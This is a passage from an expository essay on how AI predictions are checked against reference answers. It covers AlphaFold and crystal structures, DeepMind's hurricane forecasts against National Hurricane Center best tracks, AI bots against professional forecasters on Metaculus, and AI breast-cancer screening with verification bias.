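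Defenders of AlphaFold can explain away some of its errors as effects of crystal packing. In 2020 an assessor examined 105 residues, in seven proteins, where the best predictions differed from the crystal structure, and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. Kryshtafovych and colleagues infer that the predictions in these places are likely to be closer to the protein's natural shape. That is plausible, but the count is weak evidence without a comparison figure, since plenty of correctly predicted residues must also touch neighbouring molecules. Even where packing has bent a loop out of shape, a particular prediction of that loop may still be wrong. Packing also can't explain the side-chain errors that Terwilliger and his co-authors found, because they left out residues in contact with neighbouring molecules.

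Missing information causes a different kind of error. CASP gives predictors the order of the residues, but a working protein may also contain metal ions or other small molecules. In a receptor from a heat-loving microbe, the density showed a loop wrapped around a metal ion. AlphaFold2 had not predicted the ion, and its shape for the loop was close but not exact. In FoxB, it correctly placed the residues that bind two hemes, iron-containing groups the protein needs to function, but the prediction did not include the hemes themselves.

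This supports the broader criticism that matching the Protein Data Bank is not the same as matching the protein in a living cell. Cells are warm and crowded, while most of the archive's proteins were measured in crystals, often at very low temperatures. AlphaFold learned from the archive, and CASP grades it against structures of the same kind, so a distortion common to most crystals could appear in both the predictions and the reference structures without lowering any score. A better crystal can't remove this question mismatch. Comparing different crystal forms helps a little, because a feature that appears in differently packed crystals is less likely to be caused by the packing.

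Experiments in cells can test some of what a structure implies. The laboratory that studied the chickenpox virus had used cryo-electron microscopy to find which residues the antibody binds, and suspected that the virus needs them to fuse with cells. When the researchers replaced two or more of those residues, fusion weakened or stopped, and the altered viruses were less able to infect cells. This result did not depend on a crystal, a density map or a prediction, though it can't confirm the position of every atom.

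## Weather: AI and official hurricane forecasts compared with the storms

Anyone can check a five-day hurricane forecast after five days, whereas a laboratory may need years to measure a protein. Since June 2025, Google DeepMind has published live forecasts of tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes, from an AI model called WeatherNext Cyclones. In its first season, the model predicted the positions of Atlantic storms up to three days ahead more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) did. It predicted the storms' winds about as accurately as the NHC.

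### How the official forecast comes about

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of each storm's centre and its highest sustained wind at eight times from 12 hours to five days ahead. According to *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), a cycle that starts at noon Universal Time ends with a published forecast at 3 p.m. During those three hours, forecasters compare the results of many computer models. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the air, and the big ones are slow. The noon run of the main US global model, the GFS, finishes at about 4 p.m., so forecasters use its 6 a.m. run and shift it to match where the storm was at noon. They also use consensus models, which combine the results of several other models.

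DeepMind's model learned from decades of global weather records and a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026). It has no equations of motion. It takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats this step to forecast up to 15 days ahead. A forecast takes about a minute on a specialised chip, so DeepMind can run a set of 50 or more, called an ensemble, with small random variations. NHC scores the ensemble's average.

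NHC's forecasters could see DeepMind's forecasts in 2025, the first year they used AI models in live work. The official forecasts that year therefore came from experts who could consult the AI model they were being compared with.

### Errors in 2025 and 2026

The table gives average track errors for the Atlantic in 2025, in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 km). A track error is the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions. Each row covers the same storms at the same times for every forecaster. HAFS-A is a US physics model for hurricanes, and the European model is the global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

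| Hours ahead | Forecasts compared | Official | DeepMind | European | GFS | HAFS-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 193 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| 24 | 170 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 45.1 |
| 48 | 135 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 71.9 |
| 72 | 103 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 107.1 |
| 96 | 78 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 145.3 |
| 120 | 59 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 180.2 |

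Intensity errors, in knots, are the differences between the forecast and actual highest winds:

| Hours ahead | Forecasts compared | Official | DeepMind | European | GFS | HAFS-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 195 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 24 | 174 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| 48 | 137 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 24.3 | 20.2 | 15.5 |
| 72 | 104 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 16.2 |
| 96 | 78 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 32.2 | 30.5 | 20.6 |
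| 120 | 59 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 32.2 | 21.8 |

DeepMind's three-day track error was 18 percent smaller than the official one. In the eastern Pacific, its advantage appeared at longer lead times but was larger, with track errors 27 percent smaller at four days and 22 percent smaller at five. The official wind forecasts there were better than DeepMind's at every lead time.

This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. NHC issues a new forecast every six hours, so one unexpected turn by a storm can cause errors in a dozen forecasts. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two of the season's 13 Atlantic storms, so the 59 five-day comparisons come from at most 11 storms. The gap of less than five miles at five days is not evidence that either forecaster is better.

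Seasons also differ in difficulty. To allow for this, NHC compares its errors with those of a simple formula that knows only how past storms behaved and what the current one has been doing:

skill = 100 × (formula's error − forecast's error) / formula's error

The error in official five-day wind forecasts for the Atlantic was 50 percent higher in 2025 than in the previous five years. But the formula's error was 90 percent higher, so the official forecasts' skill rose from 32 to 46 percent.

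The only figures for 2026 are preliminary. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports them up to September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30 percent smaller than the official ones at five days, and its wind errors were about the same. These figures include no Atlantic hurricanes, because the season's first one formed in October. Still, a second season with the same pattern makes it hard to attribute DeepMind's more accurate track forecasts to luck.

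Experts who can see the AI's forecast still do worse than the AI, and one likely reason is that they gave it too little weight. Alet and his co-authors used storms from 2022 to find the best mix of their DeepMind model and NHC's standard track consensus. The best mix gave the model 75 percent of the weight for latitude and 89 percent for longitude, and on later storms it reduced the consensus's track errors by 28 percent on average. A forecaster who treated DeepMind as one good model among several would have given it far less weight, and in June 2025 nobody had a live record that justified more. For wind, the model's best weight was only 42 percent, so the physics models still contributed a great deal.

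The other reason is that NHC's forecasters try to keep their forecasts steady as well as accurate. Because evacuations are expensive, they change the forecast gradually and wait to see whether a shift in the models lasts. Lowry writes that they knowingly give up some accuracy to do this. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had by far the lowest track errors, but its early forecasts changed far more from one to the next than the official ones did. This is a question mismatch, since track error measures how far the forecast position was from the storm, and a mayor also needs a forecast that will not reverse itself in six hours.

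### Isaias and Melissa

AI and conventional forecasts disagreed over Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. On the morning of October 7, the National Hurricane Center moved its track east but kept it west of DeepMind's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Two days later, Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, with winds of 105 mph.

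*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a comparison of Isaias forecasts by the company HurriLab. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest of the models compared on its location. The European and US physics ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, is a co-author of DeepMind's paper and so not a neutral judge of the model, but that matters little here because everyone in Destin knew when and where the storm arrived. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only one storm, which drew national coverage partly because the AI had done so well.

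Human forecasters did better with Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025. The official track forecast issued four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, NHC's parent agency. In the same slides, NOAA rated DeepMind's track forecasts for the storm as comparable or slightly better. But the official wind forecasts beat every model at nearly every lead time, NHC's director Michael Brennan said in ECO Magazine's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season to End with Seasonal Activity Predicted Ranges* (2025). They gave Jamaica almost three days' notice of a landfall at Category 5, the highest category. DeepMind's model may have helped, since the forecasters could consult it and it had been that season's best model for both track and wind, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025).

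### Finding out where the storm was

Aircraft fly through many Atlantic storms and drop instruments into them, satellites photograph them, and buoys and coastal stations record the wind as the storms pass. These sources locate a storm's centre well, but its highest wind is harder to measure because an instrument is rarely where the wind is strongest. After each storm, NHC's specialists review all the data and produce a "best track" that gives its position and wind speed every six hours. The errors in the tables are the differences between the forecasts and this best track.

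Cangialosi and his co-authors call the best track "subjectively smoothed". A hurricane's centre wobbles, and the specialists leave out wobbles too brief for a six-hourly record to show. The best track can therefore be 5 to 10 miles or more from a position that an aircraft fixed precisely. That is up to half the average forecast error at 12 hours, but a small fraction of the average error at five days. The offset can point in any direction, so it usually adds less than its full length to the measured error. For example, a 10-mile offset at right angles to a 50-mile forecast error raises the measured error only to 51 miles.

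The reference is coarser for wind. NHC records best-track winds in steps of 5 knots, while DeepMind and the official forecast are within about one knot of each other in most rows of the second table. Rounding errors largely average out over many forecasts, but a consistent tendency to rate storms slightly too strong or too weak would not.

NHC staff produce both the forecasts and the best track used to grade them. Someone who estimated a storm's winds at 100 knots in August may well give the same estimate when preparing the best track in January. Personal judgment has little effect on storm positions. Britain's Met Office normally scores forecasts against positions that agencies issue while a storm is still active, and its *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* notes that switching to best tracks usually changes the seasonal averages only slightly. Wind estimates depend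 more on judgment. DeepMind's model may benefit from this too, since it was trained on earlier best tracks and could have learned the specialists' habits.

### Training and testing on a reanalysis

Global weather forecasters need to know the temperature, pressure and wind everywhere, including places without instruments. They fill the gaps with a reanalysis. A physics model makes a short forecast, and a program adjusts it to fit observations from the hours around the target time, producing a value for every point on a global grid. The best-known reanalysis, ECMWF's ERA5, has grid points about 31 km apart and uses observations from 12-hour windows (Alet and colleagues). Where instruments are scarce, its values come mostly from the physics model.

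Most AI weather models learn from the ERA5 reanalysis, and researchers often test them against it or a similar product, so a model can score better by reproducing the reanalysis's mistakes. DeepMind's model beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 99.2 percent of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time tested in 2023. That test scored forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis. DeepMind's model had an advantage because it had trained on earlier years of that analysis, but the physics ensemble also had one because a closely related physics model helped produce the analysis. Nobody can tell from the score which advantage was larger.

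A hurricane's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring, which a coarse grid averages with the calmer air around it. AI models that learn only from such grids predict storms that are too weak. Testing the models against the same grids would not reveal this error, but comparing them with best tracks, the official post-storm records of each hurricane's position and strength, did. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than its physics model but had essentially no skill at predicting wind, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, then added a simple correction that made the AI model's wind forecasts competitive with the best available up to seven days ahead.

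Raw observations avoid the circularity, because a reading that a weather balloon takes three days after a forecast does not depend on either the AI model or the physics model. But there are few instruments over the oceans, so observations can settle which model is better much more firmly over Europe or the United States than over the South Pacific. Each instrument also measures one spot, while a forecast value describes an area tens of kilometres across, so even a perfect forecast of the area would differ somewhat from the reading.

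For cyclones, best tracks come close to this kind of test, and DeepMind's model still leads when compared with them. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its average five-day track error was 230 km, against 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble average. DeepMind retrained the model for each test year on earlier years only, so it could not have memorised the answers. Since large-scale winds steer a storm, the smaller error is good evidence that the model predicts those winds better and has not just learned the quirks of ECMWF's analysis.

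### Why a blurred forecast can score well

Suppose a hurricane is equally likely to hit either of two towns, A and B. The town it hits will have winds of 100 knots and the other 20. One forecaster commits to town A. Another predicts 60 knots for both, which is less than hurricane strength. Many AI weather models trained to minimise the squared error, and by that measure the second forecaster does better:

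| Forecast for A and B | Squared error if it hits A | Squared error if it hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 20 knots | 0 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| 60 and 60 knots | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The blurred forecast is certain to be wrong, because neither town will have 60-knot winds, and it warns neither of a hurricane. Ordinary average error can be just as misleading. If the storm were equally likely to hit any of five towns, a forecaster who picked one at random would be off by an average of 25.6 knots per town. A forecaster who predicted 20 knots everywhere, as if there were no storm, would be off by an average of 16.

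NHC's scoring mostly avoids rewarding blurred forecasts because it measures a storm's position and its highest wind separately. A forecaster who predicts the right storm in the wrong place has a track error but no wind error, and spreading the wind over a wide area doesn't improve the score. DeepMind also trained its model to produce varied, sharp forecasts when the outcome is uncertain, using a method that penalises an ensemble whose members all give the same blurred forecast.

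Averaging the ensemble afterwards still has an advantage over any single forecast, as Alet and his co-authors acknowledge. In NHC's figures, the GFS's five-day track error in the Atlantic was 362 miles for the single forecast but 192 for the average of its ensemble. Averaging therefore explains much of DeepMind's lead over the single physics forecasts at that range. It doesn't explain everything, because at three days DeepMind's error was 67 miles and the GFS ensemble's was 100.

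The average of an ensemble can also describe a storm that none of its members predicts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that the members of ECMWF's physics ensemble split into separate clusters a few days ahead. If half the members forecast the storm passing north of an island and half forecast it passing south, the average track can cross the island.

### Thousands of ordinary forecasts, few extremes

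Weather is otherwise an excellent field for settling disputes. In 2025, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) scored 2,361 official position forecasts in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, all for times no more than five days ahead. Anyone can download the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts back to 1970 from the NHC's *Forecast Verification* (2026). DeepMind's live forecasts were public before the storms arrived, so nobody could adjust them afterwards. Forecasts also do not affect a storm's course, whereas a prediction that a bank will fail may help cause the failure.

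The forecasts that matter most are about rare events, so there are few cases to test them on. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest number on record. Rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within a day, is more common but still happened only 23 times. Forecasters score predictions of it by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total number of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. On storms from 2023 to 2025, DeepMind's model scored about 0.5, which means it had about as many false alarms and misses combined as correct warnings. The leading physics models scored just below 0.3.

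The official forecasters also predicted rapid intensification in those years better than the models available to them in real time, though DeepMind's model was live for only part of the last year. There are still too few cases to tell whether that model or the forecasters are better at this.

Models without special training on cyclones do worse at predicting a storm's highest winds. Alet and his co-authors compared their model with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model trained only on weather records. Even after they corrected GenCast's tendency to predict winds that are too weak, its error score for wind was more than twice their model's at many lead times.

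The published scores may also overstate the accuracy of some models. A comparison usually includes only storms that every model predicted. One referee of DeepMind's paper objected, in the published *Peer Review File*, that this favours "cautious" systems, which miss many storms but do well on the few they predict. According to the same file, the quality of cyclone records also varies between oceans. DeepMind's forecasting record is strongest in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. It is weaker evidence about a cyclone in the Indian Ocean, where the best track may be less accurate.

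## World events: AI systems and professional forecasters on Metaculus

Political and economic forecasts are harder to score than hurricane forecasts. No instrument records who won a war, and most forecasters give a probability, which can't be proved right or wrong by a single event. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the course of the Cold War. Tetlock began asking experts to estimate the probabilities of specific events, then waited to see what happened.

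The forecasting platform Metaculus now runs contests in which AI systems compete with people. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). In a separate contest, FutureEval, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). A margin that small could easily be due to chance.

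### Why one event can't settle a disagreement about probability

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 percent. One forecaster says 90 percent and another says 60. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
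|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% (the true chance) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The forecaster who said 90 percent scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70 percent of the time. But the penalty for a confident wrong forecast is so large that this forecaster has the worse expected score. Anyone who compared the two on a single event would therefore usually pick the forecaster with the worse expected score.

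The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect the best score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states f, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first part doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when f equals q. Scoring by the unsquared difference would lack this property. Someone who believed the probability was 70 percent would then expect a score of 0.42 for forecasting 70 percent and 0.30 for forecasting 100 percent.

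Over many such questions, the forecaster who always says 90 percent stays ahead only if the events happen more than three-quarters of the time. The chance of that is 38 percent over 10 questions and 11 percent over 100. It takes about 340 questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. Closer forecasts take more questions to separate, about 1,340 if one forecaster says 75 percent and the other correctly says 70. These figures assume that the questions are unrelated, but ten questions about the same war may provide little more evidence than one.

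Scores on different sets of questions are not comparable, because some questions, such as whether the sun will rise, are much easier than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concludes that forecasters can only be measured against each other. Researchers can also check whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events the forecaster rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who predicts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated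 but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

### Ten professionals against the ten best bots

The competitors in FutureEval are bots, programs that search for news and use language models to estimate probabilities. Many combine the answers of several models. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the round from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 questions. Metaculus picked ten professionals for their track records, and they forecast on 99 of the questions. It hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

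Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It chose the ten bots by their results on the questions the professionals did not answer. The top ten of 173 bots will include some that were lucky, but choosing them on separate questions kept that luck out of the comparison with the professionals.

The contest uses a proper logarithmic scoring rule. On a yes-or-no question, one team's lead over the other is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals give an event an 80 percent chance and the bots give it 70, the professionals lead by 13 points if it happens, but the bots lead by 41 if it doesn't. In the spring, the professionals scored better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were almost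 equal.

Wilson gives the results of all six comparisons:

| Round | Professionals' lead, in points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| January–April 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| May–August 2026 | 0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave 61 percent to the outcome that occurred would lead one who gave it 50 percent by 20 points, while one who gave it 50.13 percent would lead by 0.26 points.

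The result for spring 2025 is based on 93 questions, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 11 to 29 points in the professionals' favour. For spring 2026, the interval runs from 4.9 points in their favour to 2.4 in the bots'. Chance can't plausibly explain a change that large, so the bots did catch up over that year. They may not have gained anything since. If the teams had been equally good in the summer, chance would have produced a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5 percent of the time. This implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could be up to about six points in either direction.

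Metaculus warns that such a result does not prove a tie. If scores vary as much from question to question as they did in the spring, confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 850 questions, and confirming one of 0.26 would take nearly 20,000. At three rounds a year with 100 questions each, reaching the larger number would take about 65 years, and the bots would change in that time.

According to Metaculus, the results of the first four rounds were uncertain enough to fit a constant lead of about 15 points for the professionals. Their lead seemed to grow between late 2024 and the middle of 2025, while language models were improving quickly, but samples this small can mislead.

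The near-tie also applies only to the best bots. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring. These individual rankings are weaker evidence than the team scores, because the more competitors there are, the more likely one of them is to rank too high or too low by luck.

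The professionals may use AI too. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks the bots' main advantage is how much research they can do. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

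### What winning the Metaculus Cup shows

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, and people and bots appear on the same leaderboard. Metaculus (2026) releases new questions every week and offers $5,000 in prizes. Entrants can revise their forecasts as news comes in. Metaculus does not require such revisions in FutureEval.

A Metaculus Cup has only about fifty questions, and luck plays a large part, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the spring 2026 Cup, people came first and second, and Preseen's system came third. On August 20, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. AI systems finished that Cup in first and second place. De Neufville calls such results "more like exhibition results" than the results of strict head-to-head contests.

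*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 1,130 people entered the spring Cup. With so many competitors and so few questions, the winner was almost certainly lucky as well as skilled, so first place is harder to interpret. A prize for rank also weakens the incentive that a proper scoring rule creates. In the example above, the forecaster who says 90 percent has a worse expected score than the one who says 60, but a better chance of finishing first after one question.

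Ranks can also make a system look better than it is. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a simple bot that Metaculus built on a Google model came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. Most entrants answered only some of the questions, however, and among the 51 who answered more than three-quarters of them, the bot was also 37th, in the bottom third.

The results of the two contests are compatible. In the Cup, AI systems compete against whoever enters, while in FutureEval they compete against ten selected professionals on about twice as many questions. Both results are what one would expect if the best AI systems and the best people were now about equally accurate.

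A third comparison, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this test, which includes superforecasters, Tetlock's term for people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Forecasters could see the market price on these questions. *The copier line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price, and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI system could therefore do well on these questions by repeating human bettors' estimates.

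*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises a similar objection. In its example, superforecasters barely changed their forecast about the US Federal Reserve in response to prominent news, and turned out to be right. An AI that followed the market would have changed its forecast when the market moved. This is one case, chosen by a company with an interest in the answer, so it is weak evidence about who is more accurate. Copying is a concern on ForecastBench's market questions, but it can't explain the FutureEval results, because the bots there could not see the forecasts they were competing with.

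Metaculus's professionals are experts in forecasting, not in the subjects they forecast. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor democracy in the United States, has collected forecasts from experts in their own field. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the experts' probabilities alongside those from the Metaculus community and three AI companies. The outcomes will show which forecasts were closer, but the experts forecast only six events, far too few to show whether they or the AI systems are better judges of politics.

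### Who decides what happened

Someone still has to determine whether a forecast event took place. Forecasters call this resolving the question. Before forecasting opens, the question's author writes down what would count as a yes, the deadline, and which sources will be used to decide. When the deadline arrives, a person reads those sources and judges whether what happened meets the written criteria.

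Resolving a question often takes no judgment. One FutureEval question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, a number that the company publishes. Another asked whether, before March 15, OpenAI would file a registration statement to sell shares to the public. Its wording, though, has to make clear whether a draft would count, because US companies can first submit one confidentially.

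Small differences in a question's wording can affect a forecast more than the forecaster's knowledge of the world. In a discussion of a forecasting contest on Astral Codex Ten, one reader's estimate for a question about a song created by AI ranged from 5 to 80 percent, depending on how the judges would interpret "created". Two forecasters who gave those two numbers might therefore expect the same developments in music but interpret the question differently.

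In a well-known dispute of this kind in 2025, users of the prediction market Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. Under the rules, a consensus of credible reporting would settle the question. On June 24, Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. Holders of a digital token called UMA, who vote on Polymarket's disputed questions, decided that it was not. Photographs showed what he wore, but the rules did not define a suit, and reporters disagreed about whether this was one.

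Polymarket voters also wrongly decided another question that year that had a clear answer, whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The token holders voted yes in late March, although the two countries did not sign a deal until April 30. One large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own guidance but gave no refunds. The voters could also bet on the questions they decided, so they were not independent arbiters. Metaculus pays its winners too, but its forecasters don't vote on the answers.

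Forecasters who resolve their own predictions face the same problem of wording. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) looks back at a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI systems proved dozens of theorems, the author first thought the prediction was wrong, but on closer reading found the case more ambiguous. The wording matters here because a proof may be good enough for a top journal long before any journal has accepted it.

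When a question's wording doesn't fit what happened, Metaculus can annul it, and nobody gets a score. FutureEval's comparison leaves out annulled questions. Annulling a question is fairer than forcing an answer, but it may remove some of the most informative cases, because events that the question's author didn't foresee are often ones that most forecasters didn't foresee either.

### Distant events and conditions that never occur

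All the FutureEval questions in spring 2026 resolved within about five months. Short-term questions limit what the contests can show, as Good Judgment argues. Tetlock found in his early research that experts' accuracy fell towards chance on questions about five years ahead. Nobody knows whether AI systems do better on such questions, because those that can match professionals have existed for less than a year. A question about 2060 would take 34 years to resolve, and the answer would be evidence about a system that people had long since stopped using.

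Researchers can test AI systems on past events instead of waiting for new questions to resolve, and some claims that AI has matched human forecasters rest on such tests. Unlike questions about the future, these tests use answers the model may already have seen, as can also happen with published protein structures.

Even over short periods, forecasters who do well in most fields may not do well in all of them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Repeated misses in the same direction are much stronger evidence of bias than a single miss. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis, before the end of the year.

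Many of the most useful forecasts are conditional. A city council may want to know what would happen to crime if it cut the police budget. If the council doesn't cut the budget, the forecast can't be scored, and a prediction market has to refund the bets. When a condition has a 10 percent chance of occurring, it takes ten times as many questions to get the same number of scores. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before Alexander's article and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters.

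Even when a conditional forecast is scored, it may not answer the council's question. Alexander gives the example of a forecast that the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. It might be correct only because a bad economy helps the opposition win, not because the election result harms the economy. The forecast would score well but mislead a voter who took it as advice.

Scoring a claim about cause and effect would require seeing the same situation unfold with and without the supposed cause. Researchers at the institute are trying this in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. They can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. This lets them answer causal questions, but only about the game. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be similar in the real world, but nobody can check this directly.

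### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can also affect the event. Suppose a disease has an 80 percent chance of overwhelming a city's hospitals if schools stay open and a 30 percent chance if they close. The mayor will close the schools only if a respected forecaster publishes a figure above 50 percent. Any figure above 50 would therefore make the chance 30 percent, and any other figure would leave it at 80, so no published figure can be correct.

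The Brier score then no longer rewards honesty, because the forecaster gets the best expected score by publishing 50 percent, which is not the true chance in either case. An observer who looked only at the scores might also conclude that a forecaster was wrong about a disaster that the forecaster's own warning had prevented.

The forecaster could instead publish two probabilities, one assuming open schools and one assuming closed schools. The mayor would learn more from these, but the city can only open or close the schools, not both, so at least one of the two forecasts would never get a score.

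### Questions chosen because they have answers

Metaculus can only use questions that can be resolved, and people often disagree about broader ones. Investors who argue about Tesla want to know whether it is a good company, and its deliveries in one quarter are a small part of the answer. Tetlock's analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going. A forecasting platform would have had to ask them whether the United States and the Soviet Union would sign a particular treaty by a particular date, and correct forecasts would have been only indirect evidence about how the war was going.

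The scores also measure only the probability, not the reasoning behind it. De Neufville argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. Two forecasters may give the same high probability that a ceasefire will hold until June, one because both armies have run out of ammunition and the other because their leaders have come to trust each other. If the ceasefire holds, both forecasters earn the same score, even though their explanations lead to very different advice about what to do in July.

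## Cancer screening: biopsies, later diagnoses and panels of radiologists

When radiologists screen women for breast cancer, an AI system sometimes flags a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, that they have cleared. Three kinds of evidence might then show who was right: the opinion of a panel of radiologists, a biopsy, or the woman's health over the next few years. A panel is the easiest to arrange but the least able to show that an AI system is better than radiologists.

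### Three answer keys

In Britain, Germany and Sweden, two people normally read each mammogram. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, further readers or a joint discussion may decide. Developers of AI systems often use similar panels to label scans, since a panel needs only the scans and some of the radiologists' time. But a panel isn't independent in a dispute between an AI system and radiologists, because its members have the same training as the readers who cleared the scan. If a cancer is too faint for radiologists to recognise, the whole panel will probably miss it.

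In a biopsy, a doctor removes a small piece of tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The pathologist's verdict doesn't depend on what anyone saw in the X-ray, so a biopsy is the accepted way to check whether a suspicious spot is cancer. But doctors normally take biopsies only after radiologists have found something suspicious. If the AI system flags a scan that the radiologists cleared, there is usually no biopsy to consult.

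Later diagnoses can reveal cancers that screening did not detect. Such a cancer may cause a lump before the next appointment, which makes it an interval cancer, or radiologists may find it at the next screening. Researchers can then check whether the AI system had flagged the earlier scan. This takes years, and a woman diagnosed later may have had no visible cancer on her earlier mammogram. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss interval cancers. Even in hindsight, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 82 of them.

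An AI system may detect signs of cancer on a mammogram even when radiologists find none. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a review of 46 interval cancers, in which radiologists found no sign of 19. The AI system had given low risk scores to 12 of those 19 and intermediate or high scores to the other seven. In those seven, it may have detected something that people can't see or reacted to something harmless.

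### How missing biopsies hide missed cancers

If doctors biopsy only the women whom radiologists recall, the results leave out the cancers that radiologists miss. This is called verification bias, and it can make the worse reader look like the better one.

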